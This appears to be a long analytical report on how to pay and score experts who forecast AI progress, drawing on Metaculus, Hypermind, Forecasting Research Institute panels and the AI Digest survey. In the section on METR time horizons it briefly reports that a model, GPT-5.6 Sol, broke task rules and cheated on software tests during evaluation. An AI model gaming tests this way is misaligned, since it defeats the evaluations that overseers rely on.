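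The floor of 0.01 makes the log score much less severe. Suppose a question covers revenue from 1 to 100 billion dollars on a log scale, and revenue turns out to be 60 billion. The narrow forecast would score 15.0 lower than the honest one under the plain log score, but only 3.6 lower with the floor. A single surprising outcome is therefore less likely to decide a contest. But a forecaster also gains almost nothing by describing outcomes she considers less likely than the floor already implies.

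Metaculus now compares forecasters by their "Peer score", a forecaster's log score minus the average log score of everyone else on the question. Like Kilgour and Gerchak's wagering rule, this rewards honest forecasts unless prizes depend on rank.

Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) was a tournament that ran from December 2020 to May 2023 with a prize pool of $50,000. The foundation Open Philanthropy had recommended a $121,124 contract for Hypermind to collaborate with Metaculus on the project. The questions covered benchmark scores, computing power, counts of research papers, and economic measures such as the stock-market value of technology companies.

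By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that the site's combined forecasts had an average log score of 0.701 on these questions, compared with 2.17 on all resolved numeric questions on Metaculus. A flat forecast scores about zero, and roughly 70% of the tournament forecasts beat it. Metaculus defines the score with natural logarithms, so 0.701 corresponds to giving the outcome about twice the density of a flat forecast, and 2.17 to nearly nine times.

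The tournament's forecasts evidently fell short of the site's usual standard despite the prize money. Nobody knows how the same people would have done on the same questions without the money, so the result does not show that it failed. Prieto suggests that the questions may have been harder than usual, or may have received fewer or less careful answers. An earlier series of AI questions, answered by a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, had an average log score of 1.766, though on only 11 numeric questions.

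The tournament also shows how an overall check of calibration can mislead. Prieto found no significant bias towards faster or slower progress across all the questions, but forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and numbers of papers, and these errors cancelled out. When a forecast was too optimistic about progress, the outcome was more likely to be below the 10% quantile than between the 10% quantile and the median. If forecasters were calibrated, four times as many outcomes would fall between the 10% quantile and the median as below the 10% quantile.

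In 2023, Metaculus published an analysis of a larger set of 88 resolved numeric questions about AI, scoring forecasts by the CRPS as a share of each question's range. The community forecast, a median that gives more weight to recent answers, scored 0.096, about the same as a point estimate that missed by a tenth of the range. A flat forecast would have scored 0.172. A second combined forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result towards the extremes, scored 0.103.

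The two forecasts were close under the CRPS, but the community forecast did better under the log score. One of the analysts explained in a comment that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst questions, and that making its forecasts more extreme had made this worse. The CRPS hardly changed because its penalty on those questions was already large.

### Experts and superforecasters on the same benchmarks

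In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters for forecasts on AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons, and had them try to persuade one another. For numeric questions, participants gave a median and other quantiles, and had a small financial incentive to be accurate.

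By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened on four measures of AI progress. QuALITY tests whether a model can answer questions about long texts. The last row refers to AI systems' gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

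| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

For the three benchmarks, these figures are presumably the probabilities of a score at least as high as the one reached, since a forecaster would give almost no probability to any exact number. If so, all three scores were inside the experts' 80% ranges, and two were above the superforecasters' ranges. The four outcomes were far from independent, because the same general advance in language models contributed to all of them. If they had been independent and the superforecasters well calibrated, the chance of at least three figures below 10% would have been about 0.4%.

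Some of the difference between the groups came from how quickly they learned of new results. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95% quantile for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, although the 50.3% result appeared at about the time they were answering. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament. The experts were more likely to have heard of the result and had given higher forecasts from the start.

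Across all 38 questions, experts working in their own fields and superforecasters had nearly identical accuracy, so the superforecasters' errors on AI do not suggest a general lack of effort. Both groups erred in the opposite direction on green technology, where they expected too much progress. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost 3.50 to 4.50 dollars per kilogram in 2024, but it cost 7.50.

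Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend formula either. If participants had been paid for accuracy, one who copied the trend line would have earned more than most of those who made their own forecasts. That outcome is reasonable for a buyer who wants accurate numbers, but not for one paying for warnings of sudden change.

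### Optional ranges in the AI Digest survey

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited people to forecast developments during 2025. Its 421 participants gave a best estimate for each numeric question and could add an 80% range. On each of these questions, 35% to 39% of those who answered gave a valid range. The table, based on Epoch AI's analysis, compares the median estimates and the ranges with the actual results.

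| Question | Median estimate | Outcome | Valid ranges | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 132 | 76.5% |
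| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn | 111 | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 111 | 73.0% |

(Epoch AI revised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, so the share for that question may refer to the older figure.)

Overall, about 77% of the 906 ranges contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. As in the Metaculus tournament, errors on particular topics were large even though the overall figure was close to the target. The ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified contained the outcome more than 80% of the time, while those for revenue missed it more than twice as often as intended. But each row depends on a single outcome, so if revenue had grown to 18 billion dollars, the same ranges might have looked too wide.

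The median forecast for FrontierMath came within one percentage point of the outcome by accident, because it combined two groups whose medians missed in opposite directions. During the survey period, news came out that OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. The median of the answers given before this news was about 30% below the eventual outcome, and the median of those given afterwards was about 10% above it.

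Revenue was harder to predict. Many participants who explained their reasoning assumed that revenue would double or triple each year from the survey's baseline of $4.7 billion, which included an outdated figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the true baseline at about $6.4 billion. Tripling that would still have given too low a forecast, $19.2 billion, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold. A few participants may also have confused annualized revenue with revenue over the whole year.

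The median of the nine Metaculus forecasters from the first section, 18.2 billion dollars, was also much too low, but they had put a quarter of the probability above 26.2 billion. For an outcome of 30.4 billion, a lognormal distribution that roughly matches their median and quartiles has a CRPS of about 0.31 on the log scale, while a point estimate of 18.2 billion scores worse, at 0.51. A payment based on the CRPS would have rewarded them for assigning probability to revenue far above their best guess.

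It is unclear whether the survey gave its own participants any such reward. Epoch AI describes a leaderboard with scores from about −6 to 2 but does not give the formula. Two large subgroups averaged −0.014 and +0.059 on the benchmark questions, which suggests that zero marks a typical participant. If the ranges did not affect the score, participants had no reason beyond their own interest to get them right. The ranges were also optional, so people who had little idea of their own uncertainty could leave them out, which may have made the coverage look better than it would have been if everyone had given ranges.

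The survey's request for a "best estimate" is also ambiguous, as described in the first section. Unless participants know whether the score rewards a mean, a median or a mode, some of their disagreement may come from how they interpret the question rather than from their beliefs about AI companies.

### Three quantiles and a fee

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids that ambiguity in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month since June 2025. On most numeric questions, panelists give their 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, in which 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public took part.

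Most of the payment described is a fee. Experts receive 2,000 dollars for a full year, or about 167 dollars per survey, and superforecasters receive half as much. The typical expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the typical superforecaster 90, so experts earned roughly 227 dollars an hour and superforecasters 56. Superforecasters worked about twice as long despite the lower hourly pay, which suggests that fees are only one of several reasons people put effort into a forecast. This does not show that pay has no effect, because superforecasters may be unusually keen on forecasting.

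Panelists can also win prizes for accuracy and for well-written explanations. The panel scores quantiles with quantile loss, probabilities with the Brier score and point estimates with squared error, all of which reward honesty on a single question. Murphy and colleagues warn that large prizes for the top performers could still encourage extreme forecasts. They also rescale the scores so that difficult questions and large units do not dominate the total. If the scale is calculated from the panelists' own scores, each person's answer affects it, but the effect should be small with hundreds of panelists.

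The three quantiles make the survey quick to answer, but they leave out the tails. Someone who shared our revenue forecaster's three quantiles but was certain that revenue could not exceed 25 billion dollars would give the same answers and earn the same amount as our forecaster, whatever the revenue turned out to be. Murphy and colleagues estimate whole distributions by fitting a standard curve through each panelist's three numbers, and they caution that the results are less reliable in the tails. The panel therefore collects little evidence about the outcomes that matter most to a buyer worried about sudden change.

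Even so, quantiles give much more information than best estimates would. Murphy and colleagues combine the fitted curves into one distribution and divide its variance into the average of the individual variances and the variance of the individual means. Across all such questions, uncertainty within individuals makes up 49% of the variance and disagreement between them 51%. For the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the combined standard deviation is 22 percentage points. If the panel had collected only each person's mean, the standard deviation would have been about 15. This fits the finding from the economic derivatives auctions that disagreement among forecasters is a poor substitute for their uncertainty.

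The panel has little track record yet, but one question gave an early indication. In April and May 2026, panelists forecast the longest "80% time horizon" that an AI model would reach by the end of that year. This horizon, as measured by the research organisation METR, is the length of software task, in human expert time, that a model completes four times out of five. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours.

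On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The question asks for the longest horizon of the year, so the final figure will be at least that long unless METR revises its measurement. The public's median was already too low, and the experts' median was only 18 minutes above the new figure, with more than seven months of the year left. Some panelists may have answered after the news, which makes the medians harder to judge. We also can't tell from the medians alone how many panelists' middle 50% ranges included the eventual figure.

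### A question about what panelists will say

One question in the panel's first survey shows that a suitable scoring rule is of little use if people misunderstand what they are forecasting. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The organisers chose this form so that they could score the answers by counting panelists' choices, since nobody can objectively settle whether progress was "rapid".

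The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The first version of the paper reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble that scenario, which is a different claim. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 75% of the panel to say so, and if it does not, she expects 10% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her average for the panel's share is

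0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 10% = 23%.

Someone who is sure progress will not be rapid, but expects 23% of the panel to say it was, would also answer 23%. So the answer does not show how likely either of them thinks rapid progress is.

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The panel scores point estimates by squared error, so the first expert should report her mean, 23%. Under absolute error, her best answer would be her median, 10%, because she gives that share an 80% chance. People filling in a long survey are unlikely to work this out. At least one panelist later said he had answered as if the question asked for the chance of each scenario, and others may have done the same.

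Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out the error, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the forum post announcing the panel, quotes the new wording, that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction does not show which question each panelist had in mind. The organisers also dropped a question about AI in school classrooms from their analysis because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways.

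A question in the 2026 survey was easier to interpret. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, under a stated definition. The median expert said 80%. This is the probability of a single event, so the Brier score gives an expert a clear reason to report what she believes. But the event depends on the panel's opinion, so an expert who expects her colleagues to be too easily impressed should give a higher probability than her own view of the technology would justify.

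Experts also gave 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles for when the panel would agree, if it ever did. The medians were 2039, 2050 and 2065. For questions that nobody can settle yet, the organisers are considering payments based on other panelists' answers, such as reciprocal scoring, but they used none in the first three surveys.

### Why these results cannot rank the payment rules

We cannot determine which rule produced the best forecasts by comparing the five programmes, because none of them randomly assigned participants to different payments. Each rule was used with different participants, dates, questions and entry forms, any of which could account for the results.

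MATH and MMLU allow the closest comparison between Hypermind and Metaculus, because forecasters on both sites predicted the best scores for June 2023. The outcomes were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The Metaculus forecasts of July 2022 gave reasonable probability to both, while Hypermind's forecasts a month later included the MATH result but missed the MMLU result by a wide margin. The comparison favors the log score over a shared prize pool, but only weakly, because Hypermind's form still restricted the shape of the forecasts and the two sites attracted different people. With only two outcomes, luck could also explain much of the difference.

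The participants in the persuasion tournament would probably have given higher and wider forecasts than the Hypermind forecasters under any payment rule, because they answered later. The Hypermind forecasters who expected 12.7% on MATH answered in 2021, when the best score was 6.9%. The tournament participants answered in the second half of 2022. By then a model had reached 50.3%, and the danger of underestimating progress was obvious.

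Open Philanthropy's project offered a better opportunity to compare two payment arrangements, because it ran dozens of the same questions at the same time on Metaculus and Hypermind. But Prieto's analysis covers only the Metaculus forecasts. Even a full comparison would have been imperfect, because forecasters chose their platform and may have preferred the one whose rules suited them.

The small number of outcomes is another obstacle. By a standard power calculation, detecting a difference between 80% coverage under one rule and 70% under another, with an 80% chance of success, would take about 290 independent outcomes per rule. The AI Digest survey collected 906 ranges for only seven outcomes, and five of those were benchmark scores that tend to rise together. Adding participants would not help much, because a surprise such as the growth in revenue makes most of their ranges miss at once.

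The 2021 experiment on reciprocal scoring randomly assigned people to payment schemes, but it covered quantities such as temperatures and oil prices over less than a month. It did not test whether a strictly proper payment for whole distributions produces better forecasts of AI progress than a flat fee or a prize for the closest guess.

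## Designing payments for forecasts of AI progress

No experiment has settled which payment rule works best, so a buyer has to choose one based on theory and on how earlier schemes failed. The buyer must decide what to ask for, how to measure errors, what to do if the measure stops working, and when to pay.

### What to ask for

Whether to ask for the mean or the median should depend on the decision the forecast will inform. Suppose a supplier earns 2% of the imaginary company's revenue and is setting its own budget. Its average income is 2% of the mean revenue of 16.5 billion dollars, so it should plan for 330 million dollars. Using the median would give 200 million dollars, which is too low on average.

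A power company that reserves capacity for the same customer should plan for the 90% quantile, 36 billion, if each billion of customer revenue above the planned figure costs the company nine times as much as each billion below it. A lender worried about default might want the 10% quantile, 2.8 billion.

A buyer who serves all three should ask for a distribution, since each can calculate what they need from it. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), which describes a software package for scoring forecasts, similarly suggests scoring the whole distribution when forecasts inform decisions.

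However, a score for the whole distribution may pay very little for accuracy about the part that one user needs. As shown earlier, reporting a log standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1 costs the forecaster almost nothing under the CRPS, but it lowers the mean her report implies from 16.5 to 13.8 billion. The supplier would then budget 275 million dollars instead of 330 million. If the supplier is the main customer, it should pay for the mean directly.

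A linear contract suits that job when several people hold different pieces of information, someone is willing to subsidise trading, and the company will publish a revenue figure that settles the contract. The supplier can also use it as insurance. If it sells 20 million contracts that each pay one dollar per billion of revenue, it loses 20 million dollars on them for each extra billion, which offsets the gain from its 2% share. But heavy selling for insurance can push the price below traders' mean forecast. With only one expert, the supplier can skip the market and pay her the quadratic score for the mean.

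The buyer also has to choose a quantity that matters. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons measured on benchmarks greatly overstate the length of research tasks that AI systems can complete inside AI companies. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations and its staff did not consider any of them useful. Someone who wants to know when AI will automate research could therefore pay for an excellent benchmark forecast and still be badly informed. Benchmarks remain popular because forecasts about them are easy to settle, while companies seldom publish comparable figures about their own work.

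### Choosing a scale

AI revenue and computing power can multiply within a year, which makes scores in raw units hard to use. Suppose a contest covers two companies, one with revenue of about 10 billion dollars and one with about 100 million, and the forecaster is equally uncertain about both in percentage terms. Measured in billions, her expected CRPS is 8.6 for the first and 0.086 for the second, so the larger company accounts for 99% of her expected total. Scoring the logarithm of revenue instead gives the two companies equal weight.

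Scoring in raw units also favours forecasters who expect too little growth. If revenue doubles from 5 to 10 billion, someone who predicted no growth misses by 5 billion and someone who predicted a fourfold rise misses by 10 billion. Both were wrong by a factor of two, so a log scale penalises them equally. Since most forecasts of AI revenue have been too low, a buyer has good reason not to penalise underestimates less than overestimates.

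Epidemics pose the same problem, because cases also grow by multiplication. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, compared seven models' forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations. When forecasts were scored on raw numbers, models tended to be penalised most for predicting further growth after a peak. Scoring on the log scale penalised them more for missing the start of a rise, when numbers were still small. Switching scales rarely changed the models' ranking on a single forecast much, but it changed their ranking by average score considerably.

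The log scale works poorly for small numbers. Zero revenue has no logarithm, and forecasting revenue of 1,000 dollars when it turns out to be 100,000 is a huge relative error that may not matter to anyone. Bosse and colleagues add a small constant to every forecast and outcome before taking logarithms. As a rule of thumb, the constant has little effect on values more than five times its size, so a buyer could add 100 million dollars and barely change the scores for a company that earns billions.

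The CRPS remains proper if the buyer takes the logarithm of the forecast and the outcome before calculating it. Taking the logarithm of the CRPS itself makes the score improper, and in a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, overconfident models then got the best scores.

The buyer should also announce the scale in advance, since the choice of scale can change who wins. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) gives the example of two wind forecasts whose CRPS ranking can reverse when wind speed is converted to power.

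Neither a log scale nor a linear one suits benchmark scores well. On a log scale, going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 45% to 90%. On a linear scale, going from 96% to 98% looks trivial, although it halves the failure rate. A simple alternative is to ask experts for the probability that the best score will exceed 50%, 75% and 90%, and to apply the Brier score to each answer. This works only while the thresholds are in doubt, and fast progress can push the best score past all three before the question closes.

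Buyers who care most about extreme outcomes can still ask for the whole distribution and give some thresholds more weight in the CRPS. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) gives formulas for a version that counts only thresholds above a chosen value. If that value were 40 billion dollars, the forecaster would have no financial reason to describe her beliefs below 40 billion honestly. The buyer can avoid this by giving the lower thresholds some weight too, such as a tenth of the weight given to those above 40 billion. *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025) describes the same kind of weighting for the tails of economic forecasts. The weights have to apply to thresholds fixed beforehand, because the score would generally no longer be proper if the buyer waited to see which outcomes were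 extreme and paid more for those.

### When the measure stops working

A test can become too easy to measure the best models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since 8 May 2026: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

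With so few hard tasks, choices made during the analysis can matter more than differences between models. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. In June, its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model had broken the rules of the task. METR considered none of these figures reliable. The lowest and highest estimates are 3.2 apart on the log scale, so under a payment of 100 dollars per unit of CRPS, the choice of estimate could change a forecaster's pay by more than 300 dollars. Anyone writing a question about time horizons should therefore specify how such runs count.

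The buyer can also plan for a result beyond the reliable range. Suppose the question is about METR's longest 50% time horizon at the end of next year, and a forecaster's distribution has a median of 24 hours and a log standard deviation of 0.7. The buyer could treat every value above 16 hours as 16, in both the forecast and the outcome. The CRPS then adds up Brier scores only for thresholds below 16, so it remains proper. The buyer can still calculate the score if METR reports only that the horizon exceeded 16 hours.

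This method loses information about how far above 16 hours the horizon might be. If the result is "above 16", the forecaster has a penalty of 0.02, while a rival with a median of 100 hours has a penalty of almost zero. At 100 dollars per unit, their payments differ by at most 2 dollars, even though their medians differ by a factor of four.

Cancelling the question if METR cannot give a reliable number would reward dishonest answers. The forecaster would be paid only if the horizon was below 16 hours, so her best answer would describe only those cases and leave out faster progress. Her reported median would fall from 24 hours to about 11.

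Organisations also replace their tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new METR results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America, the updated test includes far longer tasks than the original, as well as more open-ended ones. If a contract written in May referred only to "METR's time horizon", the parties could now dispute which test should settle it.

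Corrections cause similar disputes. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* introduced a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The changes affected 42% of the original set.

backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch AI's announcements, adds that scores rose across the board while rankings stayed broadly similar. A question about which company leads would therefore probably have had the same answer on both versions, but a question about whether any model would reach a given score might not. Anyone forecasting the score in late May also had to guess how large the correction would be.

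The buyer could name the original version in the contract. Epoch AI still makes the old FrontierMath available, but someone would have to keep testing new models on it, including its flawed problems. Alternatively, the buyer could use a reference model tested on both versions. If that model scored 40% on the old version and 48% on the new one, the buyer would subtract eight points from the new result before scoring the forecasts. This adjustment is rough because correcting the benchmark may not affect every model equally. The buyer should adjust the outcome, not the forecasts, and should publish the method before anyone makes a forecast.

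A third option is to name a successor. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists a newer benchmark of 68 mathematical problems, all unsolved in August 2026, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 166. The index combines many tests and has no fixed maximum, so it should stay useful longer than any one of them. But it is harder to interpret, and few buyers have a decision that depends on whether it reaches 170.

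Small differences are a poor basis for payment under any of these options. METR (2026) cautioned in January that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A contract with a threshold that close to the current record would mostly pay for luck in the measurement.

### Paying for distant forecasts

Many important questions about AI will take years to settle. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave 2030 as the year by which AI had a 50% chance of completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037. An expert who discounts future money at 10% a year would value 100 dollars paid in ten years at 39 dollars today.

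If the delay reduces the value of every possible payment equally, the expert's best report stays the same and she merely has less reason to work on it. The buyer can compensate by raising the rate. A more serious problem arises when the value of money depends on the outcome. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will transform the economy by 2040, and that a dollar would then be worth only a tenth as much to her. A proper score pays her most, by her own valuation, if she reports

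(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%.

Raising the rate does not help, because it multiplies the payments by the same factor whether or not the transformation happens. The buyer could pay more if it happens, but would have to know how much less the expert would value money then.

An upfront bet avoids paying people in a world where they may not need the money. For example, a sceptic could give the expert 100 dollars now, and she would repay 200 dollars, adjusted for inflation, in ten years unless AI had transformed the economy. If she puts the chance of that transformation at 60% and the sceptic puts it at 10%, she expects to repay 80 dollars and he expects to receive 180.

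The bet works much like a loan at about 7% a year, so the expert would have little use for it if a bank would lend to her at a lower rate. The sceptic also has to trust her to pay. Ignoring interest, he learns only that she thinks the chance is above 50%. He would need a series of bets on different terms to find her probability, and many more to find a distribution of dates.

Payments for short-run forecasts are easier to arrange. A buyer interested in revenue in 2035 could pay for forecasts of revenue next year and the year after, then give more weight to the long-run views of people who did well. This assumes that skill carries over to longer horizons, but someone who follows quarterly sales closely may be excellent at predicting next year's revenue without having any special insight into the next decade.

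The buyer can also pay people for predicting later forecasts. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel twice about AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-level scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A forecaster hired in 2025 to predict those later averages would have been paid within a year instead of in 2040.

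This works best if the later panel is honest and knows everything that today's forecaster knows. She should then expect the panel's future mean forecast to equal, on average, her own mean today. But a later forecast is easier to predict than the outcome. Suppose the revenue forecaster expects the panel to learn enough by next year to remove half the variance on the log scale. Her 80% range for the panel's future median is then about 4 to 25 billion dollars, compared with 2.8 to 36 for revenue itself. A buyer who mistook the first range for the second would think revenue was much more predictable than the forecaster does. As with reciprocal scoring, the buyer could also be paying for an error that everyone shares.

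Hypermind has also tried a method that uses people's predictions of each other's answers. *Surprisingly-Popular Forecasting of Range Variables* (Servan-Schreiber and Balick, 2021) describes a form on which each person gives one distribution for the quantity and another for what the crowd will say. The method gives extra weight to answers that are more common than people predicted, on the theory that they reflect knowledge the crowd underestimates. One example combined the answers of 59 people in a contest on AI in 2030.

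The method gives the buyer a combined forecast immediately, but the original proof covered questions with a fixed list of possible answers. To extend the method to continuous quantities, Servan-Schreiber and Balick had to choose several settings by judgement, such as ignoring any probability below 5%. The method also does not determine what each person should be paid.

### A complete scheme for one company's revenue

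The pieces fit together most easily for the imaginary company, whose revenue next year will be known soon enough to pay for accuracy directly. Suppose it earned 5 billion dollars this year. The buyer could set these terms:

- The outcome is the first full-year revenue figure in the company's accounts. If the company publishes none by a set date, a named accounting firm supplies an estimate. (Cancelling the question instead would distort the forecasts if the company was more likely to withhold bad results.)
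- The forecaster gives her 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% quantiles, with no limit on how far apart they can be.
- The buyer publishes a baseline forecast beforehand, a lognormal distribution with a median of 5 billion and a log standard deviation of 1.
- The forecaster receives a fee of 150 dollars, plus 100 dollars times the amount by which her CRPS on the log scale beats the baseline's. If she does worse than the baseline, the difference comes out of her fee.

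The baseline prevents the buyer from paying a bonus for information that was already public, since anyone who copies the baseline earns exactly 150 dollars. It does not affect which report is best, because the forecaster cannot change the baseline's score. The five quantiles approximate the CRPS well, as in the earlier example. They also let the forecaster put a wide gap between two clusters of likely outcomes, which Hypermind's form did not allow.

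The bonuses below are calculated with the full CRPS, both for her honest distribution and for a report that puts all the probability on her median, 10 billion.

| Revenue ($bn) | Bonus for the honest distribution | Bonus for the median alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −$42 | −$87 |
| 5 | −$18 | −$46 |
| 10 | $18 | $42 |
| 30 | $58 | $16 |
| 100 | $69 | $13 |
| Expected | $13 | −$10 |

Reporting her honest distribution earns her about 23 dollars more on average than reporting only her median. Her expected CRPS on the log scale is 1/√π, or 0.564, for the whole distribution and √(2/π), or 0.798, for the median alone, and the payment falls by 100 dollars per unit of CRPS, so the difference of 0.234 gives the 23 dollars. With the five quantiles, the gain is about 22 dollars.

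A difference of 22 or 23 dollars per question could be enough to change what a busy expert does. It is about six minutes' pay for experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, who earned roughly 227 dollars an hour. An expert who already has a rough sense of the range can probably fill in four more numbers in less than six minutes. Over 40 such questions in a year, the difference adds up to about 935 dollars, nearly half of that panel's annual fee.

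But the scheme pays very little for research. An expert's expected CRPS is proportional to her standard deviation, so research that reduced her standard deviation from 1 to 0.8 would raise her expected payment by only 11 dollars, or three minutes' pay. She has even less to gain from reporting the width exactly, since reporting 0.8 when she believes 1 lowers her expected payment by only 60 cents. The payment can encourage an expert to report the range she already has in mind, but her interest in the subject and her reputation will have to motivate her to do research and refine that range.

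The buyer could pay 1,000 dollars per unit instead. The honest distribution would then be worth 234 dollars more than the median, and the research would be worth 113 dollars. The expected bonus would cost the buyer only 133 dollars per question if the forecaster's beliefs were right. However, the forecaster could lose up to 693 dollars with an honest report, so she would need a much larger fee to avoid owing money. Clearly instructing experts to give a range would cost less and may work just as well.

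### What a floor does to honesty

Most buyers will not want an expert to end up owing them money, so they will set a minimum payment. In the scheme above, an honest report earns between 81 and 219 dollars in total, whatever revenue turns out to be. A minimum total of zero therefore does not change what an honest report earns, and honesty remains the forecaster's best strategy. The minimum would limit her losses only if she gave an absurd forecast.

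A more generous buyer might guarantee the whole fee and pay a bonus only to forecasters who beat the baseline. This raises the expected bonus for an honest report from 13 to 24 dollars, but a forecaster can raise hers to about 35 dollars by claiming that revenue is certain to exceed 10 billion and keeping the shape of her beliefs above that value. She loses nothing if revenue is low, and if it is high she beats the baseline by more than an honest forecaster would. Without the guarantee, she would expect to lose 10 dollars by making the same claim.

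The guarantee encourages the expert to ignore outcomes in which she would earn no bonus anyway. Cancelling a question when the outcome is too high to measure fails for the same reason. If experts dislike risking part of their fee, the buyer can raise the fee and keep the deductions.

Training programmes can reasonably use scores that are not proper. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, designed scores for an app that teaches people to judge their own uncertainty. Proper scores for ranges confused users, who sometimes lost points even when their range contained the truth, and one terrible answer could wipe out earlier gains. Greenberg's replacements give positive points whenever the truth is inside the range and set a maximum score, but they are not proper, so a forecaster can sometimes expect a higher score by misreporting her range. Someone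 practising for her own benefit has little reason to do that, but a professional paid by the same formula would have a financial one.

### Accuracy agreements and scorable functions

The scheme above assumes the buyer picks the forecaster and sets the fee. In an accuracy agreement, an auction decides both. The buyer publishes a list of quantities, a baseline forecast for each and a scoring formula, such as 10,000 dollars for each doubling of the baseline's probability density at the outcome. Firms then bid for the right to receive the payment. A firm that expects to earn 25,000 dollars might bid 23,000 and, if it wins, submit its forecasts and collect whatever they earn once the outcomes are known.

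The winner can hire experts, build statistical models, run its own prediction market or produce the forecasts in any other way, and it has a reason to look for the cheapest method that works. The buyer only needs to know how to score the forecasts. If the contract allows updates and resale, a firm that later learns something useful could buy the contract from the winner.

However, the auction may select for overconfidence. Suppose the forecaster bids against a rival who has the same median but reports a log standard deviation of only 0.3. Under the 100-dollar scheme without the fee, the forecaster expects to earn 13 dollars per question and the rival expects 28, so the rival outbids her. If the forecaster's beliefs are correct, the rival will earn only about 3 dollars per question on average. The buyer profits from the excessive bid but receives the worse forecast. Repeated losses might drive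 overconfident firms out, but that could take years if the questions settle slowly.

Accuracy agreements also require firms to put up money long before they are paid, and US gambling law may apply to a payment that depends on an uncertain event. A buyer can reduce both problems by paying trusted firms partly through a fixed fee, but the bids would then no longer set the whole price. The buyer must also write and settle the questions, work that consultants often do under an ordinary contract.

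With scorable functions, the forecaster submits a short program that takes inputs, such as a company and a date, and returns a distribution. For the imaginary company, the program might start median revenue at 5 billion, double it every year, and set the log standard deviation to the square root of the number of years ahead. This gives a median of 10 billion and a log standard deviation of 1 for next year, as before, and a median of 20 billion and a log standard deviation of 1.41 for the year after. One line of code therefore covers any date the buyer might ask about, and the buyer can score each year's forecast with the CRPS as the results arrive.

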